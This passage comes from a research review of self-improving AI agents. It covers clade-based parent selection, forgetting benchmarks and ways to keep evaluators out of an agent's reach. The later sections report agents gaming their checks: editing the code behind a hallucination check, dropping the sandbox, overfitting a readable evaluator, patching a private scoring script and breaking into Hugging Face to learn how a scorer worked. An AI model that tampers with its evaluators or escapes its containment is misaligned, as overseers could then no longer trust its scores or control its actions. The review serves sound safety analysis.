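SICA and DGM use an agent's own benchmark score to decide whether it should produce the next version, but the rest of the run depends on how good its descendants will become. Wang, Piękos and colleagues call the gap between an agent's score and its descendants' quality the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch, and designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) to reduce it.

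HGM borrows the idea of a clade from the biologist Julian Huxley. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The value of an agent's clade is the expected score of the best agent in it when the run ends. HGM can't know this value in advance, so it estimates it from the tests so far:

```
estimate(agent) = tests passed in the agent's clade
                  / tests taken in the agent's clade
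```

Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent has attempted 20 tasks:

| Agent | Own result | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| B | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 37 of 60 (62%) |

HGM ranks B above A because both of B's children are better than A, while both of A's children are worse than A. A rule that uses only an agent's own result ranks A above B.

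HGM sometimes chooses an agent other than B because it uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate at random for each agent and extends the agent with the highest draw. If the choice were only between A and B, HGM would choose B about 90% of the time at the start of a run. This would rise to about 96% halfway through, because HGM relies more on its estimates as the budget runs down.

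HGM also separates testing from editing. DGM tests each new agent on a batch of tasks right away, even if the agent keeps failing them. HGM tests one agent on one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that looks weak.

A new agent has no descendants, so its clade estimate is just its own score. HGM therefore cannot identify B as the better parent until it has extended B at least once.

### How well do scores predict descendants?

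Wang, Piękos and colleagues measured the mismatch after each run had finished. For every agent, they compared the score of its best descendant with the number the method uses to choose parents. The table shows the correlations, which give more weight to agents with more test results. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
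|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own benchmark score has a correlation of 0.29 with its best descendant's score, so it accounts for only about 8% of the variation. This is good evidence that benchmark scores are a weak guide for choosing which agent to extend, even in coding, where skill at the task should help with self-editing.

It is less clear how much better the clade estimate is. The researchers left out the part of the clade that contained the best descendant, so that the estimate would not include the result it was meant to predict. But the remaining estimate seems to use results from the whole run, which were not available when HGM made most of its choices. The comparison also depends on the weighting. Without it, the correlations on SWE-bench Verified are 0.51 for HGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for DGM, although HGM's lead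 on Polyglot grows.

All three methods then started from the same agent and had 800 tests each:

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM leads DGM by two tasks on SWE-bench Verified, too few to show that it finds better agents. Its time saving is much larger, but at least part of that comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which a system could do without the clade estimate.

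A longer run gives better evidence that HGM finds good agents. With GPT-5 mini and 8,000 tests, HGM raised the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that aren't in that set, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved one task fewer (39.6%) with the same model.

Using clades also has a theoretical basis. Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of clade values would be enough to make the Gödel machine's decisions in a simplified setting where only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable and proofs use no resources. HGM's estimate captures a little of the Gödel machine's ability to account for future improvements, but it is based on past results, so HGM can still favour a clade that has run out of improvements.

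Other systems also need time to improve. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the lineages behind their best hyperagents pass through weaker versions. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a later system that adopts the clade estimate because useful edits to how an agent improves itself don't always raise the score immediately.

Merging the two roles makes the mismatch worse outside coding, because one task score has to measure both skill at the task and skill at editing. A separate improver can have its own score, as Skill∞'s meta-skills do, but separation wouldn't remove the problem. When Wang, Wang and colleagues used the same fixed improver on agents from four methods, the usual rules for choosing parents still often failed to select the agent that gained the most.

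### New lessons that displace old ones

An agent's average score can rise while it gets worse at one task. If a hyperagent's score falls from 0.70 to 0.60 on paper review but rises from 0.30 to 0.45 on reward design, its average rises from 0.50 to 0.525, and the system becomes more likely to build on that agent. In SelfImprove-Bench, some agents did worse when they repeated a practice task.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) introduces EvoPathBench, a benchmark that follows one ability at a time. Its tasks are six kinds of trading problems, such as markets with a lasting trend or sudden shocks. The model and tools stay fixed, and an agent can change only its memories, skills or workflows.

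The benchmark measures forgetting by giving an agent two tasks of one kind, then three of other kinds. It saves a copy of the agent's memories and skills after the second task and another after the fifth, and tests both copies on the same new problem. Any drop in score from the first copy to the second counts as a loss. Because scores vary by chance, Lin and colleagues subtract the average loss of a baseline agent that keeps nothing from one task to the next.

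Of the nine learning methods, only SkillOpt lost more than the baseline, by 0.53 on average and by 5.20 in the worst tenth of cases. Lin and colleagues find that losses are concentrated in a minority of runs, so a few agents may account for most of the forgetting.

A small loss can mean that an agent had learned little and so had little to forget. A method that stored single pieces of evidence lost less than the baseline but also scored below it in a separate test of learning.

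Agents can also fail to drop a lesson that no longer holds. In another part of the benchmark, the market followed one rule for three tasks and a changed rule for the next two. No method adapted reliably. SkillOpt fell behind the baseline after one task under the new rule and moved ahead of it after two, while a method based on written reflections was behind both times. Strongly protecting old lessons could make this problem worse.

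These failures can occur without a merged design or even an editable improver. The agents in EvoPathBench revise their knowledge, while each method's revision procedure stays the same. Regression tests on earlier tasks would catch some of the losses but require more test runs. An archive keeps the version with the old ability, but reverting to it loses the new one. To keep both abilities, a system has to combine branches, as GEA does.

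### Which failures come from merging?

Some apparent regressions are only noise. Suppose a system produces 20 equally good versions, each able to solve half of all possible tasks. If each attempts 50 tasks, the highest score will be about 63% on average, and the system will record a false gain of 13 points. A later version that scores 50% will then look like a regression.

This happens with any improver, fixed or editable, merged or separate, but the effects can last longer when the improver is editable. If it writes a false explanation for a lucky score into its own instructions, that explanation will also influence later edits.

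Self-improving systems can fail to select good changes even when they produce them. Lin and colleagues found that agents in EvoPathBench often wrote new skills that would have done much better on unseen tasks, but the methods didn't reliably select them. Seven of the nine methods beat the baseline on new tasks similar to those they had learned from, but only four did when the information the agents saw or the opponents they faced also changed.

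Merging therefore directly causes only two of the problems: edits to the task agent that break shared editing code, and the use of one score for two different skills. Other damage to the editing code comes from making the improver editable, whether or not it is merged with the task agent. Overshooting, forgetting and lucky scores can affect any system that keeps revising an agent after a few tests. More test tasks and a better rule for choosing parents are likely to help with these three problems more than splitting the program in two.

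## What has to stay out of the system's reach?

Any system that selects agents by score keeps whatever raises the score. Usually that is a better tool or a clearer prompt, but an agent can also score well by altering the tests, the logs or the scoring code, or by producing work that satisfies the evaluator without doing the job. Selection then spreads this evaluation gaming, and the system can't detect it from a drop in score, as it usually can with an accidental regression.

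Tampering and false success need different defences. Designers can prevent tampering by putting the evaluator outside the editable boundary, where the agent has no write permission. This doesn't prevent false success, because an agent can exploit flaws in the evaluator without changing its code. For example, if an automated paper reviewer accepts anything with a confident abstract, an agent can get a weak paper accepted by writing one.

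### Checks that agents have defeated

Zhang and colleagues tried using the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) to reduce hallucination, in this case agents' false claims about the tools they had used. One version scored well by defeating the check for such claims rather than making fewer of them. The check relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced, so editing that code was enough to defeat it.

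Zelikman and colleagues looked for a related problem in STOP by counting how often the model's generated code dropped the sandbox, the restricted environment it was supposed to run in. This happened in well under 1% of cases, and a warning in the prompt did not clearly help. The model may simply have removed an option that looked unnecessary. But a low rate still matters over many edits. If 0.5% of edits drop the sandbox, a run of 200 edits has a 63% chance of including at least one that does.

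METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents were not self-improving systems.

A safeguard is weaker still if the agent can edit it directly. SICA's overseer, which can cancel the agent's work, is part of the code that SICA can rewrite. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, call the general problem "optimizer-optimizee collapse". Once a system can redesign itself, it can also change any guardrail built into it.

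### Reading the evaluator can be enough

An agent can exploit the scoring code without changing it. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents can read that code. Their system, EvoTrias, evolves programs rather than agents. An unchanging coding agent writes successive solutions to a fixed problem.

One problem was to write a program that filters noisy signals. The evaluator's source code contains both the scoring rule and the test signals. Ai and colleagues ran EvoTrias and two versions of CORAL, a system in which coding agents direct their own search, with the evaluator either readable or private. They then tested the finished programs on signals not used in the search. The table shows averages across the three systems, with differences calculated before rounding.

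| Test signals | Evaluator readable | Evaluator private | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signals | 0.795 | 0.702 | +0.093 |
| New signals of the same kinds | 0.750 | 0.698 | +0.052 |
| New kinds of signal and noise | 0.712 | 0.704 | +0.009 |

Nine-tenths of the apparent advantage disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of signal. Some of what the agents learned was legitimate, since knowing the scoring rule can help in designing a better algorithm. The single-agent version of CORAL still gained 0.066 on the unfamiliar signals, but EvoTrias and the four-agent version of CORAL each did 0.020 worse on them than with a private evaluator.

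Those last differences may be noise, since each setup had only three runs, and two sets of EvoTrias runs, seemingly under the same conditions, averaged 0.733 and 0.760. The inflation on the original signals is much larger than these differences. But on a circle-packing problem, access to the evaluator changed the score by less than 1%. That evaluator scores one specified arrangement, so there is no sample of cases for a program to overfit.

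EvoTrias keeps its evaluator private in three ways. Every prompt tells the agent not to read it, a separate service runs it where the benchmark allows, and a check before each tool call blocks attempts to open its files. The agent still knows the objective, the constraints and what the metrics mean. After each attempt it receives the score, summary metrics and whether the solution was valid.

### One owner for each decision

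Ai and colleagues call this design a "separation of powers". They divide a search into three decisions: directing it, writing the next candidate, and judging the result. In their view, a coding agent should have full freedom over the writing and none over the other two. They note that none of the systems they compared keeps its evaluator private, and that several instruct their agents to read it.

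One experiment tested the division between writing and directing by giving the coding agent both jobs. Besides writing the code, the agent chose which earlier programs to build on, which lessons to record and when to change direction. The model, the private evaluator and the number of attempts stayed the same.

| Who directs the search? | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 2.634 | 0.760 |
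| The coding agent | 2.625 | 0.639 |

The version with fixed rules did much better on signal processing and slightly better on circle packing, where there was little room for improvement. Runs directed by the agent also used 19% to 28% more tokens because the agent kept rereading a growing history. The division therefore seems to have practical benefits as well as providing protection.

However, people had carefully designed the fixed rules, while the agent could not improve how it directed a search from one run to the next. The experiment shows that letting the agent direct the search can make the search worse, but it doesn't show what a well-developed editable improver could do with the same control.

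### A proof checker in a trusted runtime

Hiding the evaluator matters less if the evaluator is very hard to fool. Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable mathematical proofs, comes close. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to judge self-modifying agents modelled on hyperagents. The agents may rewrite their methods for finding proofs, their prompts and tools, and the code that makes further edits. A small fixed program, the trusted runtime, controls verification, scoring and the set of tasks.

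The runtime ignores an agent's claim to have solved a problem and applies several protections of its own:

- It combines the original theorem with the agent's proof and checks them in its own copy of Lean.
- It rejects commands that could substitute a different theorem.
- It rejects `sorry` and `admit`, which let a proof leave out a step.
- It runs the agent's code in a separate process, on a copy of the agent's files.
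- It reverses or rejects any change to its own files and records the attempt.

These rules make false success unlikely, although Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses the intended problem. But they also limit the tools agents can use. One agent's new search tool failed because the runtime doesn't allow agents to start other processes, and a simplified descendant without the tool solved only about 13% of its tasks.

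Li and colleagues kept the standard of proof fixed but let the tasks get harder. After each generation, the runtime may replace up to six problems that every new agent has solved. It moves to a harder level only when the best agent solves at least 70% of the problems at the current one. It then retests the best agent and rescales later scores. For example, if that agent solved 40% of the old set and 32% of the new one, the runtime multiplies scores on the new set by 1.25. Agents influence the choice of tasks only through proofs that Lean has verified.

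After 15 generations in a run with changing tasks, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 problems that the search had not used, up from 12.7% for the starting agent. The best agent from a run with fixed tasks solved 32.0%. The gap is 32 problems, but each setup had only one run. Li and colleagues also tested nine agents from the changing run and only two from the fixed one, so the changing run had more chances to produce a high score.

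The result shows that an agent can rewrite its own improver while an evaluator it can't edit determines what counts as success. It also shows that, even with a reliable evaluator, agents improve only at what it rewards. The runtime gave no credit for breaking a proof into verified smaller steps, and agents that tried this mostly lost to agents that repaired a complete proof.

### A kernel for an agent that edits itself at work

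Few tasks have an evaluator as reliable as Lean, and some have no benchmark at all. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its harness during ordinary work. The paper focuses on ensuring that the agent can recover from a bad edit, since there may be no score to show whether an edit was good.

Exo borrows its structure from operating systems, where a kernel controls the hardware and shared resources, and ordinary programs run above it and can crash without taking it down. Exo's protected layer works like the kernel. It controls the sandbox and holds passwords and other credentials, earlier versions of saved files, and a history that the agent can add to but not erase. The agent can edit almost everything else, including the tools, the prompts, how it uses memory, and the rules for when to attempt another edit.

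To change itself, the agent edits its source code and asks a protected program called the guardian to activate the new version. If the guardian rejects it, the old version keeps running. Krentsel and colleagues prove that no sequence of edits can erase the history if every operation on protected data goes through the protected layer and every permitted operation preserves the history.

This guarantee is useful but narrow. The default guardian checks only that the new version builds, so it would accept an edit that made the agent careless or wasteful. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that a successful build doesn't ensure that the agent works correctly or has improved. Restoring an earlier version also can't reverse effects outside the system, such as a message the agent has already sent. The guarantee doesn't apply to Exo's development configuration, which gives the agent broader write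 access.

The boundary still left Exo enough freedom to make useful changes. Krentsel and colleagues compared Exo with a copy of its starting agent that was not allowed to edit itself. On new tasks in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, both passed 96.9%, but Exo cost an average of $0.141 per task instead of $0.359. Including the cost of learning, Exo was 43% cheaper overall. Self-editing was less cost-effective when tasks seldom repeated. On quests in an online game, Exo spent $0.28 per quest point, while two ordinary coding agents spent $0.24 and $0.21.

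The table compares Exo's boundary with three others:

| System | What a run can change | What it can't change | What a new version must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | task agent and improver | evaluator, data, model and budget | run without crashing |
| Lean proof agents | proof methods, tools and improver | proof checking, scoring and rules for choosing tasks | run and return a result in the right form |
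| EvoTrias | the program that solves the problem | search rules and evaluator | produce a valid solution |
| Exo | tools, prompts, memory and rules for self-editing | history, credentials and control over activation | build successfully |

In the first three systems, a new version's score also influences whether later versions build on it. In Exo, the agent itself decides whether an edit helped, unless an operator installs a stricter guardian. Exo therefore protects the means of recovery better than it protects any standard of success.

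### Why move the boundary outward?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping selection and evaluation fixed limits how much of itself a hyperagent can change. A fixed evaluator can also become too easy, and a long search gives the system many chances to find the evaluator's weaknesses. For some work, such as writing papers, there may be no objective test to hold fixed.

Handing over parent selection is less drastic than handing over evaluation. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents edit the parent-selection rule. The system scored 0.491 with the editable rule, compared with 0.428 with random selection and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. None of the differences was statistically significant, so there is no evidence yet that making the rule editable helps. There is also a risk that an edit could favour the branch that made it, whether or not that branch is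 any good.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the evaluator evolve. Each version in the archive is a shared workspace that contains an improver, task agents and evaluators. For example, a task agent might write papers and an evaluator might review them. The improver may edit all of these components, including itself.

The difficulty is that scores from different evaluators are not comparable. If a reviewer becomes more lenient during a run, later papers will score higher even if they are no better. The system deals with this by dividing the run into periods called epochs:

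1. One evaluator stays frozen for the whole epoch and scores all the task agents.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that conferences accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it beats the current evaluator on these examples. A tie keeps the current one.
4. The system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents and rescores them with the new evaluator when the search returns to them.

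To compare evaluators, the system uses a cautious estimate of accuracy:

```
best_belief = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + right, 1 + wrong)
```

The Beta distribution represents the range of plausible accuracies given the results so far. A reviewer that judged 8 of 10 papers correctly gets an estimate of about 0.53, while one that judged 70 of 100 correctly gets about 0.62. The second reviewer's estimate is higher because its record is less likely to be luck.

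Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse a replacement evaluator can be than its predecessor. If every estimate of an evaluator's score on the fixed examples is within 3 points of its true score, the replacement's true score can be at most 6 points lower. This limit covers only accuracy on those examples, so the replacement could still be worse at judging the new kinds of work the agents produce.

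Erasing old scores was important. When the researchers kept them, replacing the evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

### What evolving the evaluator gained

The baseline combines hyperagents with the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine and keeps its evaluators frozen. The table compares the best agent from each system. The DeepSWE agents ran at low reasoning effort. On the two coding benchmarks, DeepSWE and Polyglot, ordinary tests still scored the code, and the evolving evaluator added a code review.

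| Task | Measure | Frozen evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | new tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | new tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Paper writing | papers accepted by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Proof writing | average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results are the easiest to trust because executable tests provide the final score, but the gains are fairly small. The published DeepSWE pass rates are all consistent with a test of 112 attempts, so the difference would be eight attempts. At high reasoning effort, the gap was half as large, at 85.7% against 82.1%. On Polyglot, the search reached a slightly higher score, but the main gain was that it used fewer tokens.

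For paper writing, the best writer's search used about five times as many tokens as the baseline's. Another writer from the same system used roughly as many tokens as the baseline and still reached an acceptance rate of 38.8%. All four reviewers accepted more papers from the evolved writers. Without the reviewer that evolved in the same system, the best writer's acceptance rate was about 44%, compared with 26% for the baseline. But no humans reviewed the papers, so the writers may have learned what AI reviewers like rather than how to write better papers, which would be the kind of false success at issue here.

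The proof-writing result is weaker than it looks because one of the three graders had evolved in the same system as the prover. Without that grader, the evolved prover averaged 4.03, the baseline 3.60 and a human-designed prover 4.08. Including it raised the evolved prover's average by 0.30 and the baseline's by 0.13, and barely changed the human-designed prover's. We would expect this pattern if the evolved prover had adapted to that grader, but the margins of error are too large to be sure.

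Changing the evaluator helped correct a known bias toward AI-written papers. The baseline's reviewer accepted them 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. After replacing a reviewer, the Red Queen system collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of AI-written ones, with 80% accuracy on the human-written papers.

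The correction rewards a reviewer for rejecting AI-written papers, but nobody had established that those papers deserved rejection, so it could earn the reward by recognising AI prose rather than poor research. The reviewer is also stricter than the conferences on human-written papers, since they had accepted half of those in the dataset.

Iacob and colleagues describe their approach as bringing the evaluation criterion inside the loop, but this applies only to the evaluator that agents face during an epoch. The examples with known answers, the rule for replacing evaluators and the code that runs the search stay outside. An evaluator that can change has to be judged against something fixed, so the regress that motivated self-reference returns in a different place.

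### Are separated roles safer?

Keeping the improver separate can make the system easier to control. If the improver is also fixed, a person can audit it once and then concentrate on changes to the task agent. Separation also makes it easier to limit permissions, because an improver needs to write to an agent's code, but an agent that reads unfamiliar papers or web pages usually doesn't. When one program does both jobs, a misleading instruction in a paper might reach a process that can rewrite the whole system.

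These advantages come partly from other design choices. A separate improver also needs repeated audits if it can change. A team can give different permissions to two parts of one repository. It can also freeze an improver that developed inside a merged program, as the hyperagent transfer experiments did.

Separating the improver from the agent also doesn't fix a weak evaluator. AIDE² used a fixed, separate improver, but its final research agent still gamed some tests and contained a patch to a private scoring script, so the separation had not kept the scoring code out of reach. In the EvoTrias experiments, the coding agents never modified themselves but still overfitted an evaluator they could read.

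The Lean agents are the opposite case because they are self-referential but have a strong, protected evaluator. Their results are probably harder to misjudge than those of a separated system that an LLM judges by reading its output. The quality of the evaluator and the agent's access to it seem to matter more for evaluation gaming than whether the improver and task agent share a program.

An editable improver could still make gaming more persistent. In the hyperagent experiments, useful habits such as keeping notes carried over to a new domain. A habit of looking for weaknesses in the scorer might carry over too. A fixed improver can't acquire such a habit, although its model or prompt may already give it one. None of these experiments tested whether gaming transfers.

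### Can people review the changes in time?

Zhang and colleagues warn in both the DGM and hyperagent papers that self-modifying code could become too complicated for people to understand, or change faster than they can check it. If a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated selection could also make the resulting problem worse with each generation.

How fast these systems modify themselves depends greatly on how people use them. DGM produced 80 versions in about two weeks, or roughly six a day, which one engineer could read. Exo edited itself sixteen times during a single game run. If a hundred agents each made that many edits, reviewing all 1,600 would take about 267 hours at ten minutes per edit.

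Current experiments rely mainly on containment and logging. The hyperagent runs took place in sandboxes with limited time, memory and computation and no general access to outside networks. The researchers logged every prompt, tool call and code change and kept the test tasks hidden. They acknowledge that hiding these tasks does not stop agents from gaming the training tasks, and that such safeguards may become less effective as systems grow more capable. Logs help only if someone reads them, and that often happens after the change has taken effect.

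Zhang and colleagues suggest in the DGM paper that a system could contain a part it can't modify, with the power to evaluate and halt the rest. Exo's guardian has some of that power because it can refuse to activate a new version. Krentsel and colleagues propose stronger guardians that would test a change in a copy of the environment, ask another model to inspect the change, or require a person's approval. The agent could suggest extra tests but could not change the acceptance criteria on its own.

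Requiring approval for every edit would remove much of the benefit of an agent that adapts as it works. Krentsel and colleagues leave open how to match the amount of checking to an edit's possible consequences. It might be sensible to accept a new text-search tool after automatic tests, but require a person to approve changes to permissions, logging or the improver.

Changes to the evaluator deserve the closest review, and the Red Queen design makes this fairly practical because it replaces evaluators only between epochs. Its checkpoints are spaced increasingly far apart. If the first came after 500 evaluations and each later one came at twice the previous total, a run of 8,000 evaluations would have only four checkpoints before the end. Iacob and colleagues use the fixed examples to decide each replacement, but a person could also approve it. That person would learn more from samples of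 work on which the old and new evaluators disagree than from the new evaluator's code alone.
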